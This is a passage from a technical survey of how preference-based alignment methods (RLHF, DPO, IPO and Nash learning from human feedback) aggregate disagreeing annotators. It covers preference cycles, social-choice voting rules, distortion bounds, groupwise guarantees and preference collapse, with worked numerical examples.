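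The Luce model also leaves out the disagreement that motivates Nash methods. It assumes that all annotators draw their rankings from one distribution, so it has no groups with lasting differences in taste. A cycle in the population requires such groups, like the three types of annotator that Munos and colleagues describe.

Liu and colleagues defend their setting by arguing that small panels are the typical case for language models, because few labellers judge each prompt while a model can generate any number of responses. They also argue that opinions on subjective questions may be spread almost uniformly over rankings. However, they acknowledge that labellers usually rank only a few responses, and they leave open what happens when the numbers of annotators and responses grow together.

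Annotator panels are small enough to produce cycles by chance. Suppose 64 responses have evenly spaced Bradley–Terry scores and 90% of people prefer the best to the worst. Only 50.9% then prefer the better of two responses with adjacent scores, and a panel would need about 13,000 annotators to put that majority two standard errors from a tie. No developer collects that many labels for one prompt, so a real panel will often produce cycles among responses with similar scores. But a developer who wants to please the wider population loses very little by choosing the worse of two such responses, and an equilibrium computed from the panel's cycle would mostly reflect which annotators happened to be on the panel.

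### Telling noise from a real cycle

Many datasets have only one label for each pair, which makes cycles even harder to interpret. If the majority shares around a group of three are p, q and s, single labels form a cycle with probability

pqs + (1 − p)(1 − q)(1 − s).

The two terms correspond to the two directions the cycle can run. Their sum is 25% for coin flips, 28% for the twenty-annotator example, which does contain a cycle, and 18% for the Luce weights of 4, 2 and 1, which give no cycle in the population. A high rate of cycles among single labels is therefore weak evidence that the population's preferences are cyclic.

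The direction of the cycles is more informative. Under Bradley–Terry preferences the two terms are always equal, so cycles are equally common in both directions and their total can't exceed 25%. In the twenty-annotator example, 21.5% of label triples form a cycle in the same direction as the true one, and 6.3% form the reverse cycle. Detecting this difference requires many labels for the same three responses.

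A single person can also have cyclic preferences, for example if they choose between A and B on accuracy, between B and C on tone, and between C and A on length. Asking the same questions again helps to separate a stable pattern from carelessness. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi et al., 2026) makes this distinction for language models that rank homeless households or emergency patients, by counting cycles within each run and separately measuring how much the ranking changes between runs. A judge can repeat the same cycle in every run, or give a ranking without cycles in each run but a different ranking each time. Of three models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, Llama had the fewest cycles within a run, while Qwen's rankings were the most stable between runs.

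Even a single judge's preferences can contain cycles when the judge uses several criteria, because the criteria can act like voters. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compares language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, using six measures such as accuracy, running time and output length. For each subject, the researchers treated every set of three measures as a three-member panel and looked for three models in a majority cycle. They found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. Each subject had 20 possible panels and many groups of models to search, so this result fits the theorems of Liu and colleagues, which predict cycles when there are few judges and many alternatives.

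Repeated answers from one language model can contain a similar mixture. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a model may use several coherent rankings at different times, so its combined answers form a cycle even though each ranking is transitive. It proposes a mixture of Bradley–Terry models to recover the separate rankings. Sampling more answers from such a language model would make the cycle clearer, whereas more samples would tend to remove a cycle caused by noise.

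### Human preference data

The cycles that matter most for the Nash argument arise from combining the preferences of people who are each consistent. To find them, researchers need several annotators to compare every pair among the same three responses. Confirming that one 55% majority is two standard errors from an even split takes about 400 annotators, and a cycle has at least three majorities to confirm.

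Common datasets are poorly suited to measuring how often preferences contain cycles. Preferences can't form a cycle if a prompt has only two responses, or if one labeller ranked all of them. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembles 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers to 300,000 questions, about four per question. One of its sources, SHP-2, infers preferences from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, treating a comment as preferred to an earlier one if the later comment has a higher score. Since each comment has a single score, these preferences can't form a cycle, even if the voters' preferences would have done so had they compared the comments in pairs.

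Data cleaning may remove other cycles. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes cycles as clusters of inconsistent labels on similar prompts and responses. Its pipeline corrects these labels or gives them less weight when they conflict with a trusted reward model. This is sensible if the cycles are mistakes, but it would also erase a real cycle that arises because people disagree, and a preference model trained on the cleaned data could not learn it.

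*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that there is no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences, so researchers who want to test methods on cyclic data have had to create their own. The UltraFeedback dataset has separate ratings of each response for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds cycles from it by using a different quality for each comparison. Its experiments show that a suitable preference model can learn these cycles, but they can't measure how often cycles occur naturally, because every example was chosen to contain one.

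Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard that found a preference cycle in a large electorate. This shows that cycles can occur in real populations, but a single case doesn't show how often they occur, and preferences between political candidates may differ from preferences between responses to a prompt.

### Language models as judges

Rates are much easier to measure for language models, which can judge every pair in a group. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, chose four groups of three models and had each judge compare the models' answers to the 805 AlpacaEval instructions, averaging its verdicts over both orders of presentation. The table shows the share of instructions on which each judge's preferences were inconsistent.

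| Quality of the three models | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Each clearly better than the next | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| First clearly better, other two similar | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| First two similar, third clearly worse | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three similar | 8.5% | 20.9% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate is close to the 25% expected from coin flips. Xu and colleagues suggest that it could not tell the answers apart and relied on biases, such as favouring an answer for its position. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was highest, at 8.5%, when all three models were of similar quality, and 4.0% when each was clearly better than the next. Both patterns suggest that many of these cycles come from close decisions. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* also found fewer cycles with GPT-4o than with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. All of these judges are old by late-2026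 standards, so current models may produce fewer cycles.

When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, they found no cycles in the 1,140 possible groups of three among 20 models. A few cycles appeared when they used a single verdict with the responses in random order, as would be expected if noise and position bias were responsible. Cycles therefore hardly matter for ranking whole models, but they could still matter for Nash training, which chooses among responses to each prompt separately.

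### Learned preference models

A preference model trained on many people's choices approximates the population's preference function better than a single judge does. In the Best-of-Nash experiments by Hosseini and colleagues, the Borda winner was not the Condorcet winner in 26.2% of the 64-response samples. Some of these samples may have had a different Condorcet winner, so at most 26.2% had no Condorcet winner.

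Random rankings would produce far more cycles. Under impartial culture, where every ranking is equally likely, a set of 64 responses ranked by three annotators has a Condorcet winner just under a third of the time. The comparison suggests that the preference model's judgements reflect real differences in quality among the responses, and that impartial culture greatly overstates how often a Nash policy has to mix between responses.

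The 26.2% is still hard to interpret because all 64 responses come from the same language model. The best few may be nearly tied, in which case small errors in the preference model could create or hide a cycle. Hosseini and colleagues correctly argue that choosing the response with the highest average has no guarantee in these samples, but how much this matters depends on the size of the majorities.

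### How large the majorities can be

If every annotator has a consistent ranking, each can agree with at most two of the three majority preferences in a three-response cycle. The three majority shares therefore add up to at most 2, so neither their average nor the smallest share can exceed two thirds. In the twenty-annotator example, the shares add up to 1.80.

The size of the weakest majority also limits how much a Nash policy can gain. Each response in the cycle loses to exactly one other, so a developer can instead have the model always give the response that loses by the smallest margin. In the example this is C, which loses to B by 55% to 45%. The Nash policy raises the worst-case win rate from 45% to 50%, a gain of five percentage points. If the weakest majority were 51%, the gain would be one point. With three responses, the gain can never exceed 16.7 points.

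Longer cycles can have much larger majorities. Suppose ten equal groups rank ten responses in the same circular order, but each group starts at a different response. Every response then loses to one of the others by 90% to 10%, and a Nash policy would raise the worst-case win rate from 10% to 50%. This example requires groups with strong and carefully balanced differences, but the cycles Xu and colleagues measured were most common among models of similar quality.

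Hosseini and colleagues don't report how large the majorities are in their remaining samples. If all of those samples had a three-response cycle at the top with a weakest majority of 55%, computing the equilibrium instead of choosing the best single response would raise the average worst-case win rate across all samples by about 1.3 percentage points.

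## What each method returns when people disagree

When majority preferences form a cycle, no set of scores can match every majority, but the methods can return different answers even without a cycle. The table shows the results for the twenty-annotator example, where the reference policy returns A, B and C a third of the time each. The Nash policy returns A with probability 0.17, B with probability 0.50 and C with probability 0.33.

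| Method | Setting | Policy (A, B, C) | With a vanishing penalty or many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model, offline DPO | τ = 0.1 | (0.11, 0.11, 0.79) | Always C |
| IPO, uniform opponent | τ = 0.1 | (0.27, 0.27, 0.45) | Always C |
| Best-of-n sampling | n = 4 | (0.10, 0.10, 0.80) | Always C |
| Reward model fitted to majority votes | Any τ | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | Reference policy |
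| Online DPO, judge with cyclic preferences | τ = 0.1 | (0.16, 0.42, 0.41) | Nash policy, if training settles |
| Nash-RS (correct rule), Online-IPO, INPO | τ = 0.1 | (0.25, 0.33, 0.42) | Nash policy |
| Best-of-Nash | N = 4 | (0.26, 0.41, 0.33) | Nash policy |

The last column gives the fairer comparison, because the same τ constrains a method based on win rates more than one based on log-odds. Near an even split, log-odds change about four times as fast as win rates, so DPO with a τ of about 0.4 gives the same policy as IPO with a τ of 0.1.

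### The methods as voting rules

Social choice theorists would call each of these methods a voting rule, since it turns many people's preferences into one outcome. Without a KL penalty, PPO with a reward model, DPO and IPO all follow the Borda rule and return the response with the highest average win rate. Nash methods follow the maximal lotteries rule, as Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*. They argue that developers should prefer maximal lotteries.

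Part of the case for maximal lotteries rests on Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule for ranking options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. Brandl and Brandt showed in 2020 that maximal lotteries are the only rule to satisfy the main conditions if the rule may choose at random. One of these is independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the choice between two options should not depend on whether a third is available. The Borda rule violates this condition, as a small example without a cycle shows.

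### The majority's choice and the broadly acceptable one

In an example from Liu and colleagues, two of five annotators rank the responses y₁, y₂, y₃ and the other three rank them y₃, y₁, y₂. With three responses, the usual Borda scoring gives a response two points for each first place and one for each second place.

| | Beats y₁ | Beats y₂ | Beats y₃ | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | – | 100% | 40% | 7 |
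| y₂ | 0% | – | 40% | 2 |
| y₃ | 60% | 60% | – | 6 |

The Nash policy always returns y₃, the Condorcet winner. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair scores y₁, y₂ and y₃ at 0.31, −1.24 and 0, so PPO and DPO favour y₁. These scores imply that 58% of annotators prefer y₁ to y₃, but only 40% do. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, PPO and DPO return y₁ 95% of the time, while the regularised Nash policy returns y₃ 64% of the time and y₁ 31%.

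Three of the five annotators rank y₃ first, so a method that returns y₁ goes against the majority. It does so only because y₂ is present. If the model could produce only y₁ and y₃, every method would favour y₃. Adding y₂ doesn't change how any annotator ranks y₁ against y₃, and all five rank y₂ below y₁. Maura-Rivero and colleagues use the same five rankings, with colours in place of responses, to argue that reward-based training ignores what most people want.

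The argument for y₁ is that everyone finds it at least tolerable. All five annotators rank it first or second, whereas two rank y₃ last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the Borda rule as favouring consensus candidates, and suggests that this could explain why trained models sometimes feel like "the safe average". On this view y₂ is relevant after all, because its position gives some indication of how strongly people prefer y₁ to y₃, or y₃ to y₁. The two annotators who prefer y₁ to y₃ rank y₂ between those responses, while the three who prefer y₃ to y₁ rank nothing between them.

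However, rankings are weak evidence of how strongly annotators prefer one response to another. Suppose each annotator's satisfaction with a response lies between zero and one. Both of the following populations have the rankings above.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mild majority:** three annotators | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Two annotators | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| **Strong majority:** three annotators | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
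| Two annotators | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.92 |

On average, y₁ is much better with the mild majority, and y₃ is much better with the strong majority. Neither voting rule can distinguish these two cases from the rankings alone.

The Borda answer also depends on how often y₂ appears in the comparisons. y₁ has a higher average win rate than y₃ only if y₂ makes up more than a fifth of the comparison responses. A developer whose model rarely produced y₂ would get y₃ from the same annotators. This weakens the case for y₁, since the frequency of a response that nobody ranks first has no obvious bearing on which of the other two is more acceptable.

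According to *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), the Borda rule satisfies Pareto optimality, meaning that it never ranks a response above one that everyone prefers to it. But this guarantee requires a reward model that can give each response any score. If the score has to be a linear function of fixed features, a fitted Bradley–Terry model can violate even Pareto optimality.

### Whether ordinary labels already favour the majority

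Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, defend reward-based training on different grounds. They point out that developers usually collect at most one label for each pair of responses, so the data record only which response won, not by how much. Reward fitting then follows the Copeland rule, so a response that wins all its recorded comparisons gets the highest score. They conclude that RLHF is Condorcet consistent under realistic conditions, meaning it returns the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

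The theorem concerns the winner among the recorded labels, which may not be the population's winner. Suppose we draw an annotator at random from the population of five to label each of the three pairs. y₁ always beats y₂ and beats y₃ with probability 0.4, so it wins both its comparisons 40% of the time. y₃, the population's Condorcet winner, beats each of the others with probability 0.6, so it wins both its comparisons only 36% of the time. The remaining 24% of the time, the labels form a cycle and the scores tie. With one label per pair, y₁ therefore wins slightly more often than y₃. This result is closer to the Borda answer than to the majority's.

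A reward model that generalises across similar prompts may also average their labels. This would restore information about the size of each majority, and therefore the Borda ranking.

Xiao and colleagues also recommend that developers with several labels per pair fit the reward model only to the majority's choice. In the five-annotator case, this gives y₃ the highest score, so a developer can favour a Condorcet winner without training a Nash policy. But fitting to the majority doesn't help with a three-response cycle, as the opening table shows.

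### Smith consistency and the choice of payoff

Condorcet consistency requires nothing of a method when there is no Condorcet winner. Smith consistency, a stronger condition, requires a method to return only responses from the Smith set, which is the smallest group of responses whose members each beat every response outside it. When a Condorcet winner exists, it is the set's only member.

Liu and colleagues prove that the Nash policy is Smith consistent when there are no ties. To see why, suppose that a Nash policy gives probability q to responses outside the Smith set. An opponent could copy the policy but leave those responses out. It would tie when the Nash policy gives a response from the set, and win more than half the time otherwise. The opponent would therefore beat the Nash policy overall, which is impossible unless q is zero. (If q were one, any response from the set would beat the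 policy.)

This guarantee has limits. In the twenty-annotator example, all three responses belong to the Smith set, so even a policy that always gives A satisfies the condition. The Nash policy can also leave out members of the set. In Liu and colleagues' example of four responses in a cycle, it gives three of them a third of the time each and never gives the fourth. The fourth beats one of the others two-thirds of the time but wins only 44% of comparisons against the mixture of the other three. With a KL penalty, the policy gives some probability to every response the reference policy can produce. In the five-annotator case at τ = 0.1, it still gives y₂ about 5% of the time.

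*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* works out how far these properties depend on using win rates as the payoff. Let the first player receive Ψ(P(y ≻ y')) and the second player lose the same amount. The first player's equilibrium policy is Condorcet consistent if and only if

Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(½) when t ≥ ½, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) when t < ½.

The payoff doesn't even have to increase with the win rate, provided that losing a comparison pays less than a tie and winning one doesn't. For payoffs that are continuous at ½, Smith consistency also requires

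Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½) for every t,

so that one response's gain over a tie equals the other's loss.

Win rates and log-odds both satisfy the two conditions. The problem in the five-annotator case therefore comes from averaging over a fixed pool, not from measuring preferences in log-odds. In the twenty-annotator example, a game with log-odds as the payoff has the equilibrium (0.16, 0.51, 0.33), almost the same as the Nash policy. A payoff that depends only on which response the majority prefers is not continuous, but the paper shows that it is Smith consistent too. Its equilibrium gives A, B and C a third of the time each, so Smith consistency restricts which responses can appear but doesn't determine their probabilities.

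The conditions matter in practice because a learned preference model is a distorted version of the true preference function. To keep the Condorcet guarantee, the model must give the majority's choice in each pair of responses a probability above one half, and give exactly one half when a response is compared with itself. Errors in the size of a majority don't affect the guarantee. Smith consistency also requires the model's probabilities for y over y' and for y' over y to add up to one. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* notes that several preference models in use do not guarantee this, including those of Munos and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues.

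Suppose y₁, y₂ and y₃ form a cycle with 60% majorities, and 51% of people prefer each of them to y₄. A preference model correctly gives each winner in the cycle 0.60, but when the same pairs are reversed, it gives the loser 0.30 instead of 0.40. An equal mixture of y₁, y₂ and y₃ then appears to score (0.50 + 0.60 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.467 against each of the three. Always returning y₄ appears to score 0.49, so the max-min solution is y₄, which loses to every other response.

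A developer can avoid this by querying the model in both orders and averaging the probability for y over y' with one minus the probability for y' over y. The averaged probabilities for each pair always add up to one. In the example, the winner's probability becomes 0.65 and y₄ drops out. But averaging doesn't always correct the model when it is wrong about which response the majority prefers.

### Distortion: how much average satisfaction a method can lose

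Voting criteria treat the majority's choice as correct even when the majority only mildly prefers it. Gölz and colleagues instead measure a method by the average utility of the model's users, where utility is satisfaction on a scale from zero to one. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the method's average utility, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that the method always achieves at least half of the highest possible average utility.

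No finite guarantee would be possible for Nash methods or reward fitting if people always chose the response they liked better, because a slight preference would look the same as a strong one. Gölz and colleagues assume instead that each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model:

probability of choosing y over y' = σ(β(u(y) − u(y'))).

Here u is the person's utility, and β measures how consistently they choose the response with higher utility. This β is unrelated to the KL strength or the mixture setting in Nash-MD. At β = 4.6, people choose their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time. When the utilities of two responses differ by 0.1, they choose the one with higher utility only 61% of the time.

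Because of this noise, annotators' choices partly reflect how strong their preferences are. In the mild-majority population above, the three annotators would often choose y₁ over y₃, and the overall share preferring y₃ would fall from 60% to 37%. In the strong-majority population, that share would rise to 70%. The Nash policy and the Borda rule would then both give the better answer in each population.

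With unlimited comparisons, the distortion of the Nash method is at most

D = β / (4σ(β) − 2),

which is (½ + o(1))β, where o(1) stands for a term that vanishes as β grows. At β = 4.6, D is 2.34, so the Nash policy achieves at least 43% of the best possible average utility.

The proof replaces the logistic curve with straight lines. The curve is steepest at zero, so a lead of d in utility raises a person's probability of choosing that response by at most βd/4. Because the curve flattens as the lead grows, the same lead raises the probability by at least (σ(β) − ½)d. Writing U(π) for the average utility of a policy, these two facts give

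P(π ≻ π') − ½ ≤ (β/4) U(π) − (σ(β) − ½) U(π').

Let π be the Nash policy and π' the policy with the highest average utility. No policy beats the Nash policy, so the left side is at least zero, and rearranging the right side shows that U(π') / U(π) is at most D. The same argument works under a KL constraint, because no policy within the constraint beats the Nash policy, including the one with the highest average utility.

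No method can do better if each person supplies only one comparison. At β = 4.6, suppose 18.7% of people value response a at 1 and every other response at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and every other response at 0.1. People then split evenly on every pair of responses. Response a has an average utility of 0.187 and the others 0.081, but nothing in the data distinguishes a from the rest, so with many responses any method will usually miss it. Several comparisons from each person could identify a, but Gölz and colleagues show that the limit still applies to any rule that gives little weight to a response that loses to all the others, as the Borda rule and maximal lotteries do.

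### What the bounds say about PPO and DPO

Reward fitting compares the chosen response and the best response with a pool of others rather than with each other, so the proof has to use the inequality twice, which gives an upper bound of D². *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) reduces this to 2D for the standard Borda rule, which weights all responses equally. At β = 4.6 the bound falls from 5.5 to 4.7, but D² is the smaller bound when β is below about 3.8.

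| Method | No KL constraint | With a KL constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Nash method | (½ + o(1))β | (½ + o(1))β |
| PPO with a reward model, DPO | At least (1 − o(1))β | At least exponential in β, or unbounded |

Without a KL constraint, the Nash guarantee is therefore better by at most a factor of two. Alipour and Goyal present their result as support for Borda-style methods. They prove the same 2D bound for the Copeland rule, so fitting rewards to majority votes wouldn't improve the worst-case guarantee. They also show that any deterministic rule based on rounded majority margins has a distortion of at least about 5β/8, so some of the Nash method's advantage comes from randomising. But randomising isn't enough by itself, since choosing each response with probability equal to the share of people who rank it first has a distortion that grows in proportion to the number of responses.

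The exponential result under a KL constraint comes from a mismatch between the comparisons and the reference policy. Suppose β = 4.6 and there are three responses, a, b and c. Most people (96%) give them utilities of 0.22, 0 and 1, while the other 4% care only about b and give them utilities of 0, 1 and 0. If c makes up 99% of the comparison responses, the fitted scores of a and b depend almost entirely on how often each beats c. Response b beats c 4.9% of the time and a only 4.6%, because the minority strongly prefers b. The reward model therefore scores b above a, although a wins 70% of direct comparisons with b.

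This matters only if the model cannot give c. For example, if the reference policy gives a and b half the time each and c almost never, the KL constraint effectively rules c out. PPO and DPO then move towards b, which has an average utility of 0.04, while a Nash method moves towards a, which has 0.21. At β = 10, the same construction can give a about 600 times the average utility of b. If developers choose the two responses in each pair together rather than independently, the ratio has no upper limit.

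Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the comparison responses come from the reference policy. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* finds that RLHF, which it calls "a decent utilitarian aligner", is close to the best possible average utility in this case, and that the loss stays moderate unless the mismatch between the response distribution and the reference policy is extreme. The general lower bound D also applies to matched distributions, so "close" has to allow for it, but the finding is still a strong counterpoint to the exponential result. Developers who collect comparisons of their own model's responses are near the matched case, whereas those who run DPO on a public dataset of other models' responses may not be.

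Distortion is a worst-case measure across populations, so a lower value does not mean that a Nash policy gives more utility in a typical population. The analysis also assumes that utilities are comparable between people and that a given difference in utility affects everyone's choices equally. For the regularised Nash policy, the guarantee covers only alternatives that are at least as close to the reference policy as the Nash policy is. A strong penalty for moving away from the reference policy can therefore leave the model far from the best answer without violating the bound.

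### Different answers for different groups

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) cautions that elections and preference training differ in ways that affect what voting theorems mean for language models. For example, an election produces one winner for everyone, while a chatbot can answer each person separately. If the model could tell the five annotators apart, it could give y₁ to two of them and y₃ to the other three, and everyone would get their first choice.

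The distortion guarantee for the ordinary Nash policy covers only the population average, so a small group could do much worse. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to groups of users. Its algorithm, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), produces a policy that depends on which groups a user belongs to. This policy achieves the same bound D for every group at once, relative to the best single policy for each group.

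A user may belong to several groups, such as beginners and nurses, but can receive only one answer, so training a separate Nash policy for each group isn't enough. Training one for each combination of groups could require up to 2^K policies for K groups, with little data for each. GLHF keeps one policy per group. When a user arrives, it combines the policies of that user's groups, observes one comparison and updates them. The number of comparisons it needs grows only with the logarithm of K, although small groups need more because fewer of the sampled users belong to them.

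The guarantee improves when group members want similar things. Let R be the average utility that members would gain if each received their own favourite response instead of the group's best single policy. With enough comparisons, GLHF falls short of that single policy by at most (D − 1)R. If R is 0.05 and β is 4.6, the shortfall is at most 0.07. The shortfall is zero if all members share a favourite that the KL constraint allows.

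Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained on one simulated comparison per respondent and measured utility with held-out ratings. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with the ordinary Nash method, and GLHF did better in every group they evaluated. A second experiment used ratings of six answers to one question, but a language model generated those ratings.

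Training a language model is far harder than choosing among four coffees because a model has too many possible responses to list, and the number of comparisons in the guarantee grows at least in proportion to the number of responses. Developers also have to name the groups in advance and know which group each user belongs to, both during training and when the model answers. When group membership doesn't help predict what people prefer, the bound is no better than that of a single Nash policy.

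## Variety in the outputs

A model that cannot tell its users apart can still give different answers at different times, and so serve people who disagree. Researchers call this diversity, but they use the word for several properties, and a model can have one of these properties without the others.

The weakest form of variety is a mixed policy, which a model has even if it gives one answer 99.9% of the time and another 0.1%. Preference matching is stricter because it requires each answer's probability to equal the share of people who favour it, so an answer favoured by 30% of people comes up 30% of the time. Experiments usually measure instead how much the wording or the ideas differ across several samples for one prompt. A model that phrased the majority's opinion in fifty ways would score well for variety of wording even if it never expressed the minority's view.

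### Variety that comes from the penalty

The target policies of PPO with a KL penalty, DPO, IPO and the regularised Nash methods are all mixed, because each method multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by positive factors. This variety comes from the reference policy rather than from the annotators' preferences. If annotators are evenly split between two responses and the reference policy gives the first one 90% of the time, all of these methods keep the 90–10 split, whatever the penalty strength τ.

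The next table separates the two sources of variety in the twenty-annotator example. It shows the chance that two independent samples from a policy are different responses.

| Method | Setting | Two samples differ | With a vanishing penalty or many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | – | 67% | – |
| PPO with a reward model, offline DPO | τ = 0.1 | 36% | 0% |
| Best-of-n sampling | n = 4 | 34% | 0% |
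| IPO, uniform opponent | τ = 0.1 | 65% | 0% |
| Nash-RS (correct rule), Online-IPO, INPO | τ = 0.1 | 65% | 61% |
| Best-of-Nash | N = 4 | 66% | 61% |

At τ = 0.1, IPO's outputs look as varied as those of the Nash methods. As the penalty weakens, IPO loses its variety, while the Nash methods keep most of theirs because their target is itself a mixed policy. The target is mixed only because this example has no Condorcet winner.

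### When the Nash policy mixes

Liu and colleagues prove that, if no two responses tie, the unregularised Nash policy is mixed if and only if there is no Condorcet winner. A policy that always gives one response is an equilibrium only if that response scores at least one half against every other. Without ties, that response must beat all the others, so it is the Condorcet winner. Conversely, if a Condorcet winner exists, any policy that sometimes gives another response loses to it, so the only equilibrium is to always give the winner.

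A mixed Nash policy must also include at least three responses. If it used only two, one of them would beat the other, and an opponent who always gave the stronger one would win more than half the time.

The game's payoff need not be the win rate. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* considers payoffs Ψ that are continuous at ½ and guarantee the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Such a payoff always leads to a mixed policy in the absence of a winner if and only if

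Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(½) for every t.

Liu and colleagues divide preferences into four cases. In three of them, a Condorcet winner exists and a fully trained Nash policy collapses to a single response, as reward training does, though not always to the same response. Their argument that Nash training preserves minority opinions therefore depends on the fourth case, in which there is no Condorcet winner. They expect this case to be almost universal when few annotators rank many responses, but most of the samples that Hosseini and colleagues checked had a Condorcet winner.

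With two responses, the Nash policy always gives the one that most people prefer, however small the majority. If 51% of people prefer y₁ to y₂, it always gives y₁, and if two people in a hundred then change their minds, it always gives y₂. When preferences form a cycle, the policy changes smoothly with opinion.

Mixing doesn't guarantee that every popular response appears, either. In Liu and colleagues' four-response cycle, y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₄, y₃ beats y₁ and y₄, and y₄ beats y₁, each by a two-thirds majority. The Nash policy gives y₁, y₂ and y₃ equal probability and never produces y₄.

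Two quite different populations, each made up of three equal groups, would produce exactly these majorities.

| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | y₄, y₁, y₂, y₃ | y₁, y₂, y₄, y₃ |
| Group 2 | y₂, y₃, y₄, y₁ | y₂, y₃, y₄, y₁ |
| Group 3 | y₃, y₁, y₂, y₄ | y₃, y₄, y₁, y₂ |

In the first population, a third of people rank y₄ first, but the Nash policy never outputs it. The policy outputs y₁ a third of the time, although nobody ranks it first. In the second population, the policy's probabilities happen to match the shares of first choices exactly. Both populations have the same pairwise preferences, so no method that uses only those preferences can match first choices in both. In the twenty-annotator example, the Nash probabilities also differ from the shares of first choices, but to a lesser degree.

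### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term preference collapse for cases where a trained model virtually disregards minority preferences. It too starts from a 51% majority. An accurate reward model scores the majority's response only slightly higher, but a policy that maximises the score gives that response every time. The optimisation therefore removes the minority preference even though the reward model is accurate.

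The next table shows how often each method gives the response that 51% prefer, starting from a reference policy that gives both responses equally often.

| τ | PPO with a reward model, DPO | Regularised Nash policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.0% | 50.2% |
| 0.1 | 59.9% | 52.5% |
| 0.01 | 98.2% | 73.1% |
| 0.001 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The Nash policy collapses more slowly, but it collapses all the same.

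At τ = 1, reward training reproduces the 51% exactly. Xiao and colleagues worked out when this happens by looking for a regulariser R such that the policy maximising

Σ π(y) [ r(y) + R(π(y)) ]

is always π(y) = e^(r(y)) / Σ e^(r(y')). They call this the preference-matching policy. With two responses and Bradley–Terry preferences, it gives each response exactly as often as people choose it.

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another must not change the total. This means that r(y) plus the derivative of πR(π) has to be the same for every response. Under the matching policy, r(y) equals log π(y) plus a constant, so the derivative of πR(π) must be −log π plus a constant. Integrating gives

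R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The last two terms do not affect the solution, because each has the same total for every policy. The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, a standard measure of how widely it spreads its probability. Preference matching therefore maximises the expected reward plus the entropy, with a weight of exactly one on the entropy.

The KL penalty contains the same term and one more:

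−τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) = τ × entropy + τ Σ π(y) log π_ref(y).

The extra term pulls the policy towards responses the reference model already favoured. In general, standard RLHF therefore matches preferences only if τ = 1 and the reference policy is uniform. If a 60% majority prefers one response, the reference policy is uniform and τ = 0.1, the trained policy gives that response 98% of the time. With the same majority and τ = 1, but a reference policy that gives the response only 10% of the time, the trained policy gives it 14% of the time. Xiao and colleagues emphasise that these distortions remain even when the reward model is perfect.

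For language models, the entropy term makes meaningless text more likely, because nearly all possible strings of tokens are meaningless and matching gives each a little probability. Suppose people prefer a good response to each of 1,000 poor ones by 99 to 1. The matching policy gives the good response only 9% of the time, because the poor ones together outweigh it. Xiao and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained OPT-1.3B, a small open model. Its perplexity, a measure of how unnatural text is, was about 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. With Llama-2-7B the gap was much smaller, 7.15 against 5.48.

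Their remedy applies the entropy term as before to responses that resemble natural language and heavily penalises all others. The policy then matches preferences among the natural responses. With this version, the KL divergence between the trained model and the reward model's preferences was 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, compared with 2.23 and 1.16 under standard RLHF. Both models were still well short of matching the reward model's distribution.

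A policy can also match a reward model without matching people's preferences. In the twenty-annotator example, a policy that matches the fitted rewards gives A and B equally often, although more people rank B first. Xiao and colleagues want matching only for questions of opinion, since nobody benefits from a model that repeats a common misconception as often as people believe it.

### Why a change of payoff is not enough

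An entropy term can make reward training match preferences, but *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* proves that no smooth payoff can do the same for the preference game.

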